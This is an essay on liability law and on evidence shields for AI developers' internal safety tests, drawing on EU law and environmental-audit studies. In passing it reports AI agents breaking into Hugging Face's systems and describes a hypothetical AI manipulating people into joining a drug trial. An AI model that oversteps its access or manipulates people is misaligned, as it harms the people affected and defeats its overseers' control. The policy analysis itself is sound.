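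Even under strict liability, the injured person might not win compensation, because he would still have to show that the chatbot caused his injury and, under some versions, that it was defective. The shield would still keep him from using the red team's report as evidence of a defect.

The bargain also looks odd from the developer's side, because its knowledge would no longer affect compensation and the shield would protect it mainly from punitive damages and bad publicity. The developers that least deserve that protection would benefit most. A legislature could limit this by copying the lending privilege and making the research available to set the penalty once the user had proved liability. The user would then have both strict liability and a fair chance of punitive damages, although developers would gain much less.

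Losing punitive damages would matter even more under Weil's full proposal. No court could collect full damages for a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the legal system, so he would have courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a similar but more cunning system would do something far worse.

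Weil calculates that punitive damages could deter harms up to 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure if there were 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, but only 10 times larger if there were 10. Either way, a court has to estimate how large the risk was. The developer's own risk assessments would often be the best evidence, so shielding them would undermine the proposal even if the plaintiff didn't have to prove that the developer knew about the risk.

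A legislature could instead require the company to prove that it took reasonable care. The user would then need the report much less, because a company with good test results would produce them voluntarily, and one with bad results would have to withhold them and probably lose. The company might still withhold the report and rely on an expert on industry practice to prove its care, so the statute should end the shield for all tests of the same danger once the company claims to have been careful. The shield would then again protect the company mainly from punitive damages.

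### Requiring tests and keeping them open

Like a shield's supporters, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from recording dangers. As evidence, they cite a California case that Ford lost over its internal communications about risk, and quote published legal advice that warns companies about harmful documents. The advice gives the example of an engineer who notices a possible design flaw and emails a supervisor, which is almost exactly what the tester in the chatbot case did.

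Casper and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion: the law should require the records and expose them to scrutiny. Under their 15 goals for AI regulation, developers would have to assess the risks of their most advanced systems, commission independent assessments, explain how they reduce risks, monitor systems after release and report serious incidents. The public would see redacted versions of most of these documents, and regulators would see everything. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues expect developers to take more care if they know that outsiders will read what they write.

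In the chatbot case, the law would require the company to test long conversations and keep the results. Jurors could also learn that a competitor's chatbot had failed in 2 of 200 similar conversations, compared with 14 for this company's, and ask why the company released its product anyway. In the earlier numerical example, a developer that has already run the test and has no shield makes even the expensive fix.

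Developers might object that these rules are burdensome, or that the records will lead to more liability. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. They accept that liability may grow, but say this would happen only because the evidence was persuasive. They argue that uncertainty about AI's dangers can justify delaying rules about what developers may build, but not rules about how they work. They found that, as of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared, including the EU, China and the United States, let courts compare developers' documents in this way.

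The proposal is weaker on the quality of the records, because a legislature can't require candour in a test report. A developer that fears the result could run the smallest test allowed, choose easy conversations and have a lawyer edit the report. No rule can make a tester write an email about a doubt that the official test didn't cover. Independent assessors would help with the formal tests, and whistleblower protection would help with the doubts, but the fear of creating evidence would remain. Casper and colleagues show that companies are advised to write less down, but not how often AI developers follow that advice.

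Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic because they think good records protect careful developers. US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues expect courts to use NIST's voluntary risk framework in a similar way. The framework suggests, among other actions, having a plan to stop developing or releasing a system whose risks are unacceptable. A developer that had such a plan, followed it and kept records could show a jury that it had met the standard.

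Research in the nuclear industry with judges, lawyers and insurers suggested that thorough records of how a company manages risk can greatly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But AI developers may not get the same benefit, because nuclear operators work under detailed regulation and with a cap on their liability.

Good records would not help the chatbot company, which rejected its own testers' advice. Kierans and colleagues would presumably see no problem with that, since they aim to reward responsible developers. Supporters of a shield would reply that a developer can't be sure in advance which response a jury will consider responsible.

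Kierans and colleagues also propose a safe harbour of their own, a federal programme that would certify developers' safety practices and cap the liability of those that pass, much as US law caps liability for nuclear power. Weil rejects that model for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to make companies reduce catastrophic risks. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make advanced AI safe. His second point is a serious objection to any certificate that limits what victims can recover, but less of an objection to a rule that requires tests and leaves liability unchanged, because an imperfect test still produces evidence.

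### The European Union's disclosure rule

The EU has gone further than the United States in combining strict liability with access to a company's files. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

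Suppose the chatbot company releases its product in Germany in January 2027 and a user suffers the same injury. He has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Medically recognised psychological harm counts. He does not have to prove that the company was careless or knew of the defect.

The injured user first gives the court enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. His chat log and a doctor's report would probably be enough. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by redacting documents or limiting who may attend a hearing. It can also make the company present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would help a user faced with thousands of pages of test logs.

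If the company refuses to disclose the red team's report, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but that would be difficult while hiding its own tests. If it hands over the report, the 14 failures help the user prove the defect. Refusing therefore gains the company little. Once the user has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused his injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

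A company that never ran the test has no report to disclose, so the user can't use this presumption. He may be able to use another, which applies if the case is so complex that it would be excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused his injury. He then only has to show that this is likely. The recitals, which give the reasons for the directive, add that he doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof would be too difficult (European Union, 2024).

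Not knowing about a defect is also a poor defence. A company can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but under the recitals this depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company itself knew. If a competent red team could have found the flaw, a company that had no red team is still liable. The directive therefore removes most of the legal advantage of not testing, and does so without hiding anything from the user.

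Separate rules require some of the tests. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document how they evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Developers give these documents to officials, not to injured people, but a court in a product liability case could order a company to disclose its copies.

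If a European country gave AI developers an evidence shield, the shield probably could not cover these claims. The directive forbids national rules that give consumers more or less protection than it does, except where it allows them.

The directive still leaves a good deal to national courts, including how specific a request for evidence must be. A user who has never heard of the red team's report might have to describe it to get it, which is a bigger obstacle in countries with no tradition of American-style discovery. Countries also have to pass their own laws to apply the directive. The German parliament did so in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

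The directive does not provide for punitive damages. It covers material losses, and pain and suffering where national law allows. European users therefore give up less when they no longer have to prove what a company knew, but they also have less power to punish a company that knew of a danger and did nothing. An American state could copy the directive and keep punitive damages, in which case a company's internal warnings would matter as much as they do now.

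Some injured people cannot claim under the directive at all. Only individuals can use it to claim for their own losses, and they cannot claim for property they use only for work. In 2022 the European Commission proposed another directive to help people whose claims depend on fault. Under the proposal, cep's *AI Liability* explains, if a company defied an order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

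In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the law to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it is a company and not a person.

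## Whether such protections produce more testing and less harm

Several industries already have legal protections for their own safety research, so evidence can settle part of the disagreement about how such protections would change companies' behaviour. An ideal study would count the tests companies ran before and after they were protected, check whether they corrected the problems they found, and measure whether fewer people got hurt. No study does all of this, mainly because companies don't disclose most of their tests. Researchers usually have to infer an increase in testing from other measures, such as the violations companies report or the pollution they release.

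The best evidence comes from environmental audits in the United States. Oregon made audits privileged in 1993, and over the next decade other states passed privilege laws, immunity laws or both. EPA adopted a federal audit policy in 1995. Because the states passed different laws at different times, economists can compare them.

### What companies confess to

EPA cited the number of organisations that had used its policy as evidence that the policy was succeeding. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 self-disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with the violations EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but only 17% of those EPA found itself. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 failures to tell the authorities about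 batteries containing sulphuric acid. The average fine for a self-disclosed violation, before any reduction, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in EPA's administrative cases and over $500,000 in its court cases.

The limits of EPA's leniency may explain the difference. EPA forgives only the punitive part of a fine, so a company that discloses a violation must still pay the part that reflects what it saved by breaking the rules. It can expect to pay less by disclosing only if it thinks the chance of getting caught otherwise is greater than those savings' share of the full fine. GTE had saved only about $52,000, and the punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so disclosure made sense if GTE saw more than a 2% chance of getting caught. For a factory that had saved a lot of money by not treating its waste, the savings might make up half the fine, and it would disclose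 only if it thought EPA would probably catch it.

Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations. Companies may confess to small violations to distract EPA from large ones. They may also fear private lawsuits, since a neighbour can sue over an illegal discharge more easily than over a missing form. If that fear is the main reason, the study gives shields some support, because EPA's policy doesn't protect companies from such suits. But the data can't show which explanation is right. The data also leave out any company that audits itself, repairs a leaking valve and tells nobody, which would be a success for safety.

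*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) made the suspicion that companies use small confessions as a distraction more plausible. Stafford studied about 631,000 sites that handle hazardous waste, of which 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. She estimated that disclosure cut a site's chance of an inspection the next year by four-fifths on average. A company could therefore confess to a paperwork error and be much less likely to be inspected the next year. An AI regulator that rewarded disclosure in the same way might receive many reports of trivial chatbot errors and few like the red team's report in the chatbot case.

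The size of this effect is uncertain. To separate the effect of disclosure from the reasons companies disclose, Stafford assumed that state immunity laws influence disclosures but not inspections. That assumption fitted her 2007 data, but in an earlier study of larger sites she had found more inspections in states with immunity. When she repeated the 2007 analysis for large waste producers alone, the effect was only marginally significant.

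The same study gives the most direct evidence on whether legal protection changes what companies disclose. Immunity roughly doubled a typical site's chance of disclosing a violation, but only from about 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Privilege had no detectable effect. Because privilege rewards companies for testing in private rather than for telling the government what they found, this result is only limited evidence against an evidence shield.

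Inspections may matter more than either protection. Stafford found that sites with frequent inspections were more likely to disclose violations, and Short and Toffel reached a similar result in separate work on EPA's policy. However, *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught, and found no evidence that inspections encouraged disclosure. Because the comparison group contained only companies that had been caught, the study could easily have missed the effect of inspections on other companies.

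### Whether companies correct more

EPA's policy requires companies to correct the violations they disclose, but they might have corrected as many without it. A better measure is whether inspectors later find fewer violations. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, followed about 9,500 large hazardous-waste sites from 1992 to 2001. She estimated that a typical site under the federal policy had an 18% chance of a violation in a given year. If its state also made audits privileged, the chance fell to 15%, even though inspectors visited slightly less often. If the state added immunity, it rose to 16%. The federal policy had no clear effect in most of the country.

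This is encouraging for supporters of a privilege, but Stafford had no data on audits, so she couldn't tell whether the privilege worked by producing more of them. She also recorded only whether a site was in violation, so a mislabelled drum counted the same as a dangerous leak. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, add that she didn't control for nationwide changes from year to year. Many states passed privilege laws in the mid-1990s, so if compliance was improving everywhere at that time, her analysis could have wrongly attributed that improvement to the laws.

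A shield also can't help much if testing doesn't improve compliance, and the evidence on that conflicts. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describe two earlier studies. One found that sites complied better with air-pollution rules when their parent companies, all large and listed on the stock market, had audit programmes. The other found that audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance at hazardous-waste sites in Michigan. The studies covered different kinds of pollution and different periods, so they could both be right. Evans and colleagues also studied air pollution in Michigan, and their estimates of the effect of audits depended on whether they accounted for how companies divide decisions between headquarters and individual sites.

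In Michigan, a site that wants immunity for what an audit finds must notify the state beforehand. These notices are the closest thing researchers have to a count of private audits. But Michigan began offering audit privilege in 1996, and the notices Evans and colleagues used start in 1998, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the protection led to more audits.

### Whether less pollution followed

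Guerrero and Innes came closest to measuring harm. They added up the toxic emissions that factories reported in 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003, for a total of 22,408 observations. They estimated how emissions changed when a state adopted a new law, allowing for national trends and for lasting differences between states and industries. In one version of their model, privilege reduced emissions by 15.7% of the average, and complete immunity raised them by 11.7%. In another version, which accounted for the previous year's emissions, the reduction from privilege was 8.1% and the increase from immunity was 4.5%.

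These results fit the theory well. A privilege makes it safer for a company to look for problems but leaves the fines in place if a regulator finds them independently. Immunity also encourages companies to look, but it removes much of the penalty for causing a problem, so they take less care to prevent it. For AI, the results favour an evidence shield over the kind of immunity the Illinois bill would give. *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), the published version of the study, again found that privilege tends to reduce pollution.

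This is probably the strongest evidence that supporters of a shield have, but it is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Of the 26 states with either protection, 20 had both. Adding the two estimates together gives a fall in emissions of only about 4% in those 20 states, in either version of the model. Four states had privilege alone and two had immunity alone, so the separate estimates depend heavily on a few states and on differences in timing. An unrelated change in some of those states, such as a new industrial policy, could have distorted the estimates. Stafford's 2005 study covers many of the same laws in the same years, so its similar result is only partly independent confirmation.

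Guerrero and Innes also had no data on audits, and total emissions are a rough measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others and some factories are far from any houses. The state laws generally kept audits from regulators as well as from private plaintiffs, and companies may have responded mostly to the lower risk of fines. If so, a law that protected AI developers only from lawsuits by injured people would have less effect.

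Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied individual companies instead of state laws. They found that sites with already clean records that committed to policing themselves under EPA's policy later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators paid them less attention. Sites with a history of violations that made the same commitment showed no significant improvement, and regulators didn't relax their scrutiny of them. A later version with the same title reports that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance.

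A company that volunteers for such a programme may already have decided to improve, so it is hard to say how much of the change the policy caused. Even so, if the split between companies with good and bad records carries over to AI, protection would help careful developers become more careful and do little about the ones most likely to hurt someone. Because the federal policy only reduces penalties, neither version of the study shows what would happen if companies could keep their research out of court.

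### Hospitals and data breaches

The evidence from medicine is weaker because it consists largely of opinions. Since 2005, US law has given hospitals a legal privilege for the reports on medical errors that they prepare for patient safety organisations, which gather such reports from many hospitals and look for common causes. A survey published in 2019 by the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. Four-fifths said the feedback had helped prevent further errors.

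Hospitals that pay for a service and keep using it are likely to speak well of it. The survey didn't compare injuries at participating hospitals with injuries elsewhere, and it couldn't show how many errors the hospitals would have analysed without the privilege. It does show that many hospitals will share reports when the law protects them, which supports protected reporting more than it supports shielding all internal research.

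Medicine also has an example of safety research that came from legal claims. The Closed Claims Project pooled data from malpractice claims and used them to develop better practices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report on insurance for AI agents, credits the project with helping to bring about a sharp fall in deaths while making insurance easier to get. Other medical advances probably contributed to the fall. But the project shows that an industry can learn from claims how to prevent injuries, and a shield that kept developers' records out of lawsuits would make claims over AI less informative.

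In cybersecurity, efforts to keep research out of court have sometimes damaged the research. In 2023 Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods reported on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers who directed an investigation to keep it privileged often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and strictly limited which of the company's staff could see the findings. These lawyers also frequently refused to share written findings with insurers and regulators. A company could therefore pay for a thorough investigation while its engineers learned little about how to prevent the next breach.

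Interviews are good evidence of how this happens, but they can't establish how often it happens or whether these companies suffer more breaches afterwards. Critics can cite the finding as proof that secrecy harms safety, while supporters can cite it as a reason for a separate statute that lets engineers read everything.

Trout and colleagues would use insurance to get companies to investigate. They recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim over an AI agent. A company that needs the insurance money then has a reason to commission a full report, even if a plaintiff might later obtain it. Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers run or require red-teaming when deciding whom to insure. They want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting database like NASA's for aviation,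 and clarify who is liable for what.

These are proposals, not results, and their lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks. Most insurers cover AI agents only because their existing policies don't mention them. They haven't priced the risk, so they have little reason to require tests. If insurers started requiring tests, developers would test more without any change to the law of evidence.

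### What AI developers do without a shield

AI developers already publish some results that can be used against them, such as the test scores that the Raine family cites against OpenAI. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed serious incidents that happened during testing.

Such disclosures are not always voluntary. If an AI system breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the victim may discover the attack and announce it first. Developers also publish test results to reassure customers and governments, and choose which tests to describe and in how much detail.

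Other research stays private or comes out late. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and that it was reluctant to release papers that helped competitors or showed its Gemini model in a poor light. That spring, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available. The most likely motives in these cases are competition, reputation and haste, which an evidence shield would not address.

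The closest reported example of what supporters of a shield fear comes from virtual reality rather than AI. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on young people's safety in its virtual-reality products. They said this began after a leak of internal research embarrassed the company. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. If the employees are right, legal fears did prevent some research. But their account doesn't show whether a shield would have changed the lawyers' advice, because a privilege protects a company from court-ordered disclosure, not from employees leaking documents to journalists.

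Neither the disclosures nor the withheld papers show how much testing a shield would add. Both come from research that developers did under the present rules, so they don't show which tests developers decided not to run. A developer that publishes nothing may have tested its model thoroughly or not at all.

Even if some states adopted a shield, the environmental studies would be hard to repeat for AI. A factory in Ohio is subject mainly to Ohio's rules, so economists can compare it with one in a state with different rules. An AI developer usually tests a model once and releases it everywhere. Ohio's shield would protect the developer from only some of its possible lawsuits, so the developer might not change its testing. If it did, the change would affect users in every state.

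A legislature could get better evidence by introducing a shield for one kind of danger at a time. It could first require developers to tell a regulator, in confidence, how many tests they ran each quarter for self-harm and for fraud, how large the tests were, and what they corrected. After a year, it could shield the self-harm tests but not the fraud tests. If self-harm testing then grew much faster than fraud testing, the shield would be a plausible reason. Developers that wanted the shield extended might inflate the numbers, so the regulator would need to check the quality of the tests and whether the corrections worked.

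### How closely these fields resemble AI

The effect of a legal protection depends on what else pushes companies to be careful. The table compares the fields with AI in the United States.

| Field | Who inspects | How visible the harm is | Whether victims can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Federal and state inspectors, who can take their own samples | Often measurable, though illness may appear years later | Yes, but it can be hard to trace an illness to one factory |
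| Hospitals | State officials and accreditation bodies | Usually limited to one patient, with a medical record | Yes, and the medical record stays available |
| Data breaches | Few routine inspections | Often hidden until the company or the attacker reveals it | Yes, though many struggle to prove a loss |
| AI models | No routine government inspections of most models | Often hidden in private conversations, with failures spread across many users | Yes, but courts have settled few of the main questions |

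The best evidence comes from pollution, where regulators inspect sites themselves. In Stafford's 2007 study, they inspected only 3% of hazardous-waste sites in a year but found violations at about a third of those they visited. A company that used its audit privilege to ignore a leak therefore still ran some risk that an inspector would find it. The American AI laws rely mostly on developers' reports about themselves, so keeping developers careful depends more on lawsuits. A shield that limited those lawsuits would probably weaken deterrence more than an audit privilege does.

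The same difference could also make a shield more effective at encouraging tests. If AI developers mainly fear lawsuits, protection from lawsuits should change their behaviour more than it changes a factory's. The environmental studies can't show which effect would be larger, so the fall in emissions that Guerrero and Innes found is a poor basis for predicting a shield's effect in AI.

Harm from hospitals, like harm from AI developers, usually reaches one person at a time. But an expert who reads a patient's record can often tell whether the doctors were careless, even if the hospital's own review is privileged. A chat log records a single failure and seldom shows whether the developer was careless. An injured user would therefore lose more from a shield over the developer's safety research than a patient loses from the hospital's privilege.

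Data breaches are probably the closest match. The companies are often technology companies, inspections are rare, and one flaw can affect millions of people who then sue together. This is also the field where researchers have most closely studied what happens inside companies when lawyers try to protect an investigation, and they found that some engineers never saw the results.
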